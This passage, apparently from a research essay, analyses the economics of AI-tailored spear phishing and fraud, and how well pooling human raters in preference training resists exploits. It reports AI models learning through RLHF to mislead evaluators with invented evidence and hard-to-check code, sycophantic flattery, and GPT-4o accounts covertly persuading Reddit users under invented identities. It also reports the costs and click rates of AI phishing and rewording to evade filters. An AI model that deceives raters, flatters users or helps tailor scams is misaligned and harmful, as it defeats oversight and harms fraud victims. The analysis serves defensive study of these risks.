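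The scammer can also send everyone the same opening message and have the chatbot fit the story to what each person reveals once they answer. The extra cost c then applies only to the people who reply.

### What AI-written phishing costs and achieves

Phishing emails are meant to make people open a harmful link or give away information. In spear phishing, the attacker writes the message for a particular person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent harmless imitations of phishing emails to 101 people, recruited mostly around universities. The participants had agreed to receive what they thought would be marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

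| Email | Fitted to | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | University audience, loosely | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Students and researchers in general | 54% |
| Written by AI | Each individual | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | Each individual | 56% |

The AI system searched for public information about each person and wrote the email without help. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do the same work by hand, while the AI did it for about 4 cents.

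The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation that suited students of any subject. The experiment therefore compared individual tailoring by AI with a good common message, rather than with tailoring by experts, and found no difference. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error was about 28 percentage points either way, so either approach could still have a large advantage. Heiding and colleagues expect that a single email would do worse with a more diverse audience.

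The AI and expert emails got equal numbers of clicks, even though participants in the AI groups were more likely to say that personalization had made them trust the email. Among those who answered a follow-up question, about 40 percent in the two AI groups gave this reason, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group.

These results can be used in the cost condition. Heiding and colleagues put the payoff from a successful attack at $136 and assume that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to one, the median rate for legitimate online marketing, so a click is worth about $3.20. Individual tailoring raised the click rate by 42 percentage points compared with the adapted spam, so it would pay at any cost below about $1.35 per target. Four cents is far below that, but thirty-four minutes of labor would cost about $3 at the average Russian wage, which the researchers use for a low-wage attacker,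 and about $19 at the American one. Compared with the experts' common email, tailoring gained nothing, so it would not have paid even at 4 cents.

The paper's own estimates are more favorable to AI. They include 15 minutes of labor for each ordinary email and 30 minutes for each expert one, although a mass mailer writes the text only once. They also leave out the work of turning a click into money, so Heiding and colleagues think the estimates probably overstate profits for every method.

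The researchers also estimated the AI system's fixed cost at $16,120 of an engineer's time. At the median conversion rate, an attacker would need about 10,000 targets to recover that cost and earn as much as in an ordinary job, or about 54,000 at the lowest rate considered. Software thus makes tailored deception what Herley called a scalable attack, in which most of the expense comes before the first message.

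*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version, covers the same 101 participants, so it is not a replication. The best new evidence is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses. According to a summary by the security company Phishing Tackle, personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about 3 cents each.

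If tailoring triples the success rate, then p_t − p_u is twice p_u. At 3 cents per message, tailoring would pay whenever the generic message earns more than 1.5 cents per recipient. This assumes that a click on a tailored email leads to a payment as often as any other click. The gain would also be smaller against a better generic message, as the experts' email showed.

Other studies suggest that more detail usually makes deception more convincing, but that mistakes backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers judge emails that GPT-4o wrote using four levels of detail about their jobs. Each additional level raised the average rating of how convincing the email was by 2.4 points out of 100 and increased the odds that people said they would click by 28 percent. Going from the lowest level to the highest added about 7 points and roughly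 doubled the odds. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew that every email was fake and only stated what they would do, so these figures don't predict clicks in a real inbox.

AI can also replace skilled writers without outperforming them. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the organization worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

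### What fraud losses reveal

A reader of *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, an online summary of the 2024 experiment, asked why scammers were not already making full use of the method. The researchers replied that it was "just a matter of time". Official figures for 2025 show large and growing losses to fraud, but victims linked only a small part of those losses to AI.

According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to the US Congress, consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. Reported losses have risen since 2020 largely because more people have reported losing $100,000 or more. Most victims never report their losses, and the agency estimates that the true cost in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

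Impostor scams, such as calls from a fake bank or government office, led to more than a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses, or about $3,500 per report. Investment scams cost victims $7.9 billion, with an average loss of over $10,000. At the success rates in the first example, a success worth $10,000 raises the break-even cost of tailoring from $19 to $190 per target, so tailoring by hand at $50 would be profitable even for human scammers.

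SecureWorld (2026) reports that internet crime complaints to the FBI added up to $20.9 billion in losses in 2025. The FBI's annual report included a section on AI for the first time. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all reported losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

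That doesn't mean AI doubled what scammers took from each victim. Investment fraud involves large sums with or without AI, and it accounted for about 70 percent of the AI-related losses but only about 40 percent of all losses. The FBI puts total investment losses at $8.6 billion, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of this involved AI. The bureau warns that its AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them.

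Higher estimates of losses don't show how much fraud uses AI either. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) extrapolates from the FBI data to $148.2 billion in total losses and $6.3 billion in AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the losses reported to the FBI, so AI's share is about the same as in the FBI data.

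None of these totals separates tailored scams from mass ones. A scammer might use AI to write to one widow about her late husband, or to make a fake celebrity video for a million viewers, and both would count as AI-related fraud.

### Better mass messages and better filters

AI also makes it cheaper to find universal exploits by trial and error, the way campaigns test their advertisements. A language model can write hundreds of versions of a scam for very little money, and a mass mailer can test them on the recipients.

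If such a search raised the success rate of the common message in the first example from 0.1 to 1 percent, the threshold for tailoring would fall from $19 to $10. But tailoring that cost 10 cents per target would still pay unless the common message's success rate came within 0.01 percentage points of the tailored message's. At that price, the choice depends almost entirely on whether tailoring improves the message at all.

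Tailored messages are also harder to filter. Many filters recognize text or links that people have already reported, so once someone reports one copy of a mass email, the others are easier to catch. Heiding and colleagues had to rewrite the spam they had planned to use for their control group because email programs blocked it. They argue that emails written separately for each target make this kind of filter obsolete.

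However, a language model can reword the same bank warning a million times without knowing anything about the recipients, and this would also defeat a filter that looks for copies. Such filters therefore give attackers a reason to vary the wording, but not to study each target.

Defenders can also use language models to judge an email's purpose instead of comparing its text with known scams. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 381 emails, and it caught 97 percent of the phishing attempts with no false alarms. It caught all nine phishing emails written by experts but only 81 percent of ordinary ones, so careful writing did not help an email escape detection. The set contained only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15 percent, which is far too high for a working inbox. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model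 Coding Agents* cites research in which existing filters, including some based on language models, failed against attacks that AI agents had reworded.

### Winning attention outside the laboratory

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), published two weeks after the US midterm elections, that such results have not carried over to politics or social media. If AI persuades as well as it does in experiments and costs so little, its effects there should be easy to see.

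Tadepalli's best evidence concerns campaigns that used chatbots to text voters. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved by 10 points, a typical shift in laboratory conversations, the average shift across all targeted voters would be 0.17 points.

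His other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can miss by that much for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. AI also did best in experiments when it had conversations with people, which these advertisements don't allow.

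Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. But OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and these were early ones.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI conversation costs almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the saving is only a quarter to a half. The people persuaded may also not stay persuaded. In an election campaign they will hear from the other side too, and Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, adds that whatever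 led them to their original view is likely to influence them again.

Tailoring seems to help more in phishing than in political persuasion, perhaps because a phishing email must first get the recipient's attention. Researchers pay participants to read a political message, so a personal detail can help only by making the argument more convincing. The recipient of an email can delete it after a glance, but a familiar name or project may persuade them to read on. If so, tailoring is most valuable for getting an initial response, and the same argument may work well enough on everyone after that.

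Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional in overall persuasive ability. But Linch also describes evidence that lab tests may underestimate how persuasive AI is. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people debate each other's opinions. The accounts appeared to change minds more often than 98 percent of human users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where paid raters judged similar arguments.

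The Reddit accounts used invented identities, including that of a rape victim. An ethics board would normally forbid this, but real deceivers have no such limits. But the forum was an easy place to persuade people, since its users come to have their opinions challenged. The two percentiles also come from different measures, so lying may explain only part of the gap.

Future AI systems may also not need to compete for attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people may be unable to avoid AI even if they try, and that it could influence their friends and most of the information they see. An assistant that someone consults every day already has their attention. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, agrees that today's systems are within the human range of persuasiveness but thinks they could soon exceed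 it. We can learn little about either possibility from the midterms, because the campaigns' chatbots had to approach voters as strangers.

Despite the weak results in politics, automated fraud could still succeed because it needs to persuade far fewer people. A campaign needs to sway a noticeable share of the electorate, so a reply rate of 1.7 percent is a failure. The same rate would give a scammer 17,000 conversations from a million texts. If one in a thousand of those people lost $10,000, the average loss in an investment scam, the scammer would collect $170,000.

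## What combining many raters can and cannot filter out

Developers combine the judgments of many raters when they train an AI system, so a trick that works on only a few raters may lower more ratings than it raises. A scammer, by contrast, can make money even if only one target in thousands falls for the scam.

Suppose raters score answers from 0 to 100 and overrate a flattering but wrong answer by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between raters. One rater might overrate it by 15 points and another underrate it by 5. If n raters score the answer independently, the variance of their average is 100/n, so the average of 100 raters has a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging almost removes the differences due to susceptibility and fit, but it leaves the shared error of 5 points, so the developers get a precise but wrong score.

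### The jury theorem and its reversal

Majority voting can amplify an error that voters share. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result on majority voting in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

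If the coin is weighted toward the wrong answer, the same reasoning makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

| Number of raters | Majority wrong if each rater errs 30% of the time | Majority wrong if each rater errs 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 98.3% |

A strong universal exploit puts raters in the last column, where a larger panel does more harm than a small one.

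Raters can be reliable in general and still be wrong more often than right on some questions. Suppose they err 20 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 80 percent of the time on misleading ones, and one question in ten is misleading. A single rater is wrong 26 percent of the time, and a majority vote of nine raters is wrong 11.6 percent of the time. Even an enormous panel would still get the misleading 10 percent of questions wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem with this result, in which the circumstances that members share limit how accurate even a very large group can be.

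Jury theorems assume a fixed mix of questions. Preference training changes the mix, because it makes a system produce more of whatever raters prefer. If raters prefer misleading answers, the share of those answers will rise above one in ten.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes, partly because the answer they are all judging influences each of them. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but that shared evidence, language and surroundings still push their votes in the same direction.

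Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error across answers, and ρ the correlation between two raters' errors on the same answers. The variance of the average error of n raters is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the number of independent raters who would do equally well, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. If ρ is 0.2, 100 raters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and no panel can be equivalent to more than 5.

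An exploit's effect has a part shared by all raters and a part personal to each, and ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from the shared part varying between answers. An error that raises every answer's score equally doesn't contribute to ρ, and it does little damage because it doesn't change the answers' ranking.

Training raters the same way can raise ρ substantially. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) calculates that if twelve evaluators' biases correlate at 0.9, the panel removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The panel members' random errors still average out, so the panel looks far more consistent than one person but is almost as biased.

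Correlation between votes also makes majority decisions less reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist Krishna Ladha's 1992 work modeled voters who influence one another, and his 1995 work is among the results in which more independence improves majority decisions. Kaniovski (2008) proves that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make its decisions worse until the jury reaches a certain size.

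Panels of AI judges can lose much of the benefit of combining votes because their members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine language models from 2024 and 2025 decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 94 percent expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy.

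By the same measure, Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4 and 5.8 independent judges. This estimate overstates how well people resist universal exploits, because the majority of people defined the truth, and a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

A panel can be useful even if it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. *RoPoLL* (2026) found that 13 AI judges were correlated enough to cap a panel of any size at about 1.4 to 2 effective votes, depending on the data. This cap is a reason to keep panels small.

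### What diversity does for a panel

Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) is a well-known argument for diversity. In their model, a randomly selected team outperforms a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. When one member of the random team gets stuck, another can often continue.

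In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that any one solver sometimes fails and that all of them together always succeed, so the whole group unsurprisingly beats copies of its best member. When she repeated the accompanying simulation, teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is less critical, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when it does.

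Even a sound version of the Hong-Page theorem would have little bearing on raters who face an exploit. Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that the model assumes all solvers value solutions in the same way and never replace a solution with a worse one. An exploit makes raters prefer the worse answer, which these assumptions rule out.

Another result by Hong and Page, the diversity prediction theorem, fits panels better. It holds for any set of numerical estimates:

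squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

Suppose an answer deserves 50 points and three raters give it 60, 70 and 80. The squared error of their average equals their average squared error minus the variance of their scores, or 467 − 67 = 400. If they give it 40, 70 and 100 instead, the variance is nine times as large, but the squared error of the average is still 1,000 − 600 = 400. Romaniega criticizes Page for suggesting in a lecture that a large collective error requires low diversity. More diversity helps only when it brings in people who err in the opposite direction or err less, and there are few such people when an exploit is universal.

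The formula also means that the squared error of the averaged rating is never larger than the raters' mean squared error, even under a universal exploit. A majority vote has no such guarantee, as the table of error rates shows.

### How preference training differs from a vote

In preference training, usually only one rater or a few compare a given pair of answers, so each judgment contains individual quirks at nearly full strength. The reward model averages across raters by learning from many similar answers that different people judged. Its score for a new flattering opening reflects the typical reaction of raters if 1,000 of them have seen such openings, but its score for a trick that only two have seen may depend mostly on what those two happened to like.

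*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of many raters ranks answers by Borda count, assuming unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. This ranking matches the ranking by average rating if raters differ in the same way on every answer. Otherwise, it can neglect how strongly people feel. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot for college applicants learns to stop mentioning a grant for low-income students because most users slightly prefer other information, even though a minority badly needs to know about the grant.

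The Borda count can also reject an exploit that would win a majority vote. Suppose raters compare a good honest answer, a poor honest answer and a deceptive one. Raters who are fooled rank the deceptive answer first, and the rest rank it last. If it fools 60 percent of raters, it wins 60 percent of its comparisons. The good answer always beats the poor one and beats the deceptive one 40 percent of the time, so it wins 70 percent on average. The reward model therefore scores the good answer higher, while a majority vote between the two would choose the deceptive one. The reward model would rank the deceptive answer first only if it fooled more than two thirds of raters.

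A varied pool of raters filters out tricks through this average, so cues about who is judging undermine it, as in the earlier example of a flattering reply that only 2 percent of users liked. Suppose one trick wins 80 percent of its comparisons with honest answers in one half of the pool and 20 percent in the other, and a second trick does the reverse. Each trick wins only half the time overall, but a reward model that can tell the halves apart can favor the trick that works on each, and the system can then win 80 percent of the time in both. Adding a third group of raters wouldn't prevent this, because the system could learn a third trick for that group.

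### Other ways to combine judgments

Developers could instead collect several judgments of each answer and combine them by a stricter rule. Suppose an exploit gains 5 points with each rater it fools and loses 3 with each rater who sees through it. The table compares three exploits with an honest answer, using nine independently chosen raters for the two voting rules.

| Rule | Fools 70% of every group | Fools only one group, 20% of raters | Fools everyone except one group, 20% of raters |
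|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | +2.6 points | −1.4 points | +3.4 points |
| Majority of nine | Wins 90% of the time | Wins 2% of the time | Wins 98% of the time |
| All nine must agree | Wins 4% of the time | Almost never wins | Wins 13% of the time |
| Average in the least favorable group | +2.6 points | −3 points | −3 points |

In this example, all four rules stop an exploit that works on a minority of raters, although the average rating would let it through if the other raters didn't mind it.

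The table has no column for personalized exploits because their success depends on who judges them. An answer fitted to one person but shown to the whole panel does about as badly as an exploit that works on only a minority of raters, because it was fitted to almost none of them. But if each rater scores their own conversation with the system, each sees a version fitted to them, and the exploit does as well as a universal one.

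A worst-off-group rule, which scores each answer by the group that likes it least, makes the clearest difference in the last column, where one group sees through a trick that fools everyone else. But developers need to know the groups beforehand. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related method that doesn't require this. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and they judged answers by the bottom of that range. They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13 percent and was almost as accurate about helpfulness. This method relies on disagreement in the data, so it can't filter out an exploit that pleases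 everyone.

If raters make errors independently, requiring all nine to agree would stop all but about 4 percent of attempts, even with the universal exploit. A system that tried 100 versions of the exploit would still get about four past the panel. The requirement would also block 96 percent of good answers if each rater recognized them only 70 percent of the time. If the same answers fool everybody, agreement among nine raters is hardly more informative than one rater's opinion.

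Arbuzov likewise found in simulated hiring that switching between averaging three interviewers' ratings and giving each interviewer a veto barely changed how much their shared biases affected who got hired. If a good answer and a universal exploit receive the same ratings from the same people, no rule that uses only those ratings can tell them apart. Developers would need other evidence, such as a check against the facts.

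### Lessons from ensembles of classifiers

Computer scientists have tried to protect image classifiers in a similar way, by combining several models or defenses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations and found them hardly stronger than their individual components against an attacker who knew how the combinations worked. They suggest this may be because the same altered pictures often got past several defenses.

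*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) argues that training models to have different weaknesses leaves fewer attacks that can fool them as a group, because such an attack has to exploit a weakness that several of them share. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also argues that attacks which transfer between members are likely to fool the whole ensemble, but finds that reducing transfer is not enough if each member is easy to fool directly. This suggests that a varied group of raters still needs each person to judge carefully.

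Diversity can also help the attacker. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically and in experiments with 54 models that attacks developed against more models, and more varied ones, tend to work better on unseen models. The attacks on CLIP encoders improved in the same way when the search could draw on a larger pool. If raters are like these models, a system that learns to please a large and varied panel should get better at pleasing everyone else, whether or not its answers are good.

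To see how this could happen, suppose a system writes 100 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest average rating. Each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and correlate at 0.2 with other raters' errors.

| Raters who score each answer | How far they overrate the winner | How far new people overrate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 13 points | 9 points |
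| 100 | 11 points | 11 points |

A single rater mostly picks an answer that happens to suit that rater and doesn't impress other people much. A panel of 100 picks an answer whose shared effect is nearly the largest available, and that answer misleads new people about twice as much as the single rater's pick. If the answers also differed in real quality, the larger panel would be better at finding the good ones, because quality appeals to most raters too.

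## Which differences between raters have been shown to help

A second rater can correct the first only if the two make different mistakes. To show this, a study needs questions with known answers, responses from a system that has learned to make them appealing, and several people's judgments of each response. Few studies have all three. Most record what raters like or where they disagree, which isn't the same as recording their mistakes.

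### What voters like in common

Public chatbot comparisons collect the most judgments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes one of them, Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Because the site reveals the names only after the vote, visitors can be swayed by a model's style but not by its reputation.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, found much smaller effects in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They separated the effect of an answer's style from that of the model that wrote it. They estimate that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text beats an otherwise evenly matched answer about 52.6 percent of the time. The figure is 52.0 percent for length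 and 53.9 percent for variety of vocabulary. The 72 percent is higher partly because it includes differences between models, and the models that wrote longer answers may also have been better.

A longer answer may be more complete, so these votes don't show that people were wrong. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for style, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with other benchmarks didn't show that the new ranking measured ability better. The votes also don't show how widely people share these tastes.

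### The taste for flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether different kinds of people all like flattery. They ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people talked with an AI about a real conflict from their past, and the AI either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be wrong. Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher. Those replies also made them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

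None of the traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, including demographics and personality, significantly changed how much people preferred the flattering AI. But the test could easily have missed real differences. In the live conversations, flattery raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a 7-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). If the true effect were 0.6 points for half of the participants and 0.3 for the other half, the study would have missed the difference about two times in three, even before correcting for the number of traits tested.

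Other evidence suggests that the taste for flattery is common but far from universal. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels. Most (54.6 percent) said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Raters like these could help a panel resist flattery if their preference is stable.

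Raters may also punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When simulated users pressed it to accept wrong answers, it was accurate 81.9 percent of the time with instructions to be objective, 59.6 percent with no special instructions and 8.7 percent with instructions to flatter strongly. In separate studies, about 400 people who had not seen this test discussed policies with the model or got its feedback on their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

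### When training raises raters' error rates

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured mistakes directly. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, and had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, with the model arguing for one of them. One reward model for this task was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. Ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. In this task, the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

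| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 pp | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 pp | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 pp | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. The arguments contradicted themselves less often and supported wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

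The shares in the last column are well above the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that many people were affected, not just a few gullible ones.

The programming study also shows how much the raters' errors had in common. The students' judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other but at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the truth were the only thing their judgments had in common, they would have correlated at 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. After removing the part due to the truth, the correlation is still about 0.5. By the formula for correlated panels, no number of such students would provide more information than about two independent ones. This is a rough estimate from a small group, but it fits the fact that the students wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so they would tend to miss the same bugs.

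The first row of the table is the closest thing to evidence of transfer between raters. The reward model learned from members of the public voting on ordinary chatbot answers, yet the model trained with it fooled 35 other people doing a different task. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 23.5 percentage points, almost as much as with the reward model built from judgments of similar arguments (24.1 points). The trained model must have learned something that works on people in general, or at least on both groups.

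No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with human raters and newer models. In a related study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent and made the model's language more misleading. Those figures describe the model's language and don't measure how often anyone believed it.

### How much groups differ

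Studies of safety ratings provide the best evidence of differences between raters. In the DICES dataset, people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe after users had tried to provoke it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the ratings that 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 of these conversations. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Seventy percent of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters, so a pool with few Black raters could have passed it as safe.

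Across many items, however, group membership explains little of the variance between raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analyzed eight datasets, including DICES and PRISM. Age, gender and ethnicity explained on average 5.25 percent of this variance. Cultural zone, a grouping of countries with similar values, explained 5.08 percent when analyzed separately.

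These percentages describe how strict or lenient raters are overall, the b_i term in the four-term sum. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, a share of 5.25 percent means the demographic groups' averages have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Recruiting from every group would remove this small bias, but most of the variation would remain because it is between individuals within the same group.

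Groups can still differ sharply on particular items, as they did over the lynching remark. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that a pool chosen without regard to culture would rate as safe about 10 percent of the items that raters from some part of the world consider unsafe. A varied pool is therefore more useful for catching specific problems than for correcting the average score.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) covers more of the world, with ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, but it is less useful for this question because each participant rated their own conversations. If a Kenyan and a Canadian gave different scores, they may have disagreed about what makes a good answer or just received different answers.

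Demographics also do little to predict a new rater's judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that they barely improved a model's predictions for people it had not seen in training. Attitudes may be more predictive. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographics or survey answers alone improved predictions of individual ratings by 10 percent, and both together by 22 percent.

### Values and facts

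None of these figures measures how often raters are wrong. Two raters who disagree about whether the lynching remark is unsafe may both understand it, or one may have been careless. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from rater error.

Raters' inconsistency causes some of their disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the less consistent half of raters judged content 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistency wasn't related to demographics, so recruiting raters from more groups wouldn't fix it.

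On questions of value, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that when ratings serve as evidence of harm, developers need a wide range of raters so that someone notices each kind of harm. The pool doesn't have to match the population. Ten Indigenous raters in a pool of 250 may notice a harm that the other 240 miss, but a majority vote would override them.

The case for demographic variety is weaker for questions of fact. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), demographics don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. Politics may be an exception. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters labeled social media posts about US elections, and the strongest demographic link was between their ideology and whether they called a post speculation. Since people more readily believe headlines that suit their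 politics, including raters from both parties should help catch false claims that favor one side. It would help less with invented statistics about a neutral subject.

### Expertise, attitudes and time

Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. If three experts made independent mistakes, at least one would catch 82 percent of the errors, but at least one would also object to 27 percent of the correct assessments. If they all missed the same errors, three experts would catch no more than one expert would. Noticing a problem didn't always affect the result. The experts revised 21 percent of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct assessment.

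Experts sometimes disagree, which could make a panel more useful than any one member. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training judged whether data analyses had major methodological errors, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, these analyses had no answer key, so some of the disagreement may have been about what counts as a major error.

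Recruiting raters by their attitude to AI looks more promising. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those who liked AI more corrected fewer of its mistakes, and the half who liked it least were more accurate overall. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery was also more effective at convincing people with positive attitudes to AI that they were in the right. A similar difference between raters may explain the results of *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), in which raters checked errors marked in translations. Most removed the false errors that researchers had planted, but a minority often accepted them. Developers could recruit more people who are skeptical of AI, or use planted errors to identify careful raters. Raters who enjoy effortful thinking may also be somewhat harder to persuade, as earlier experiments suggested.

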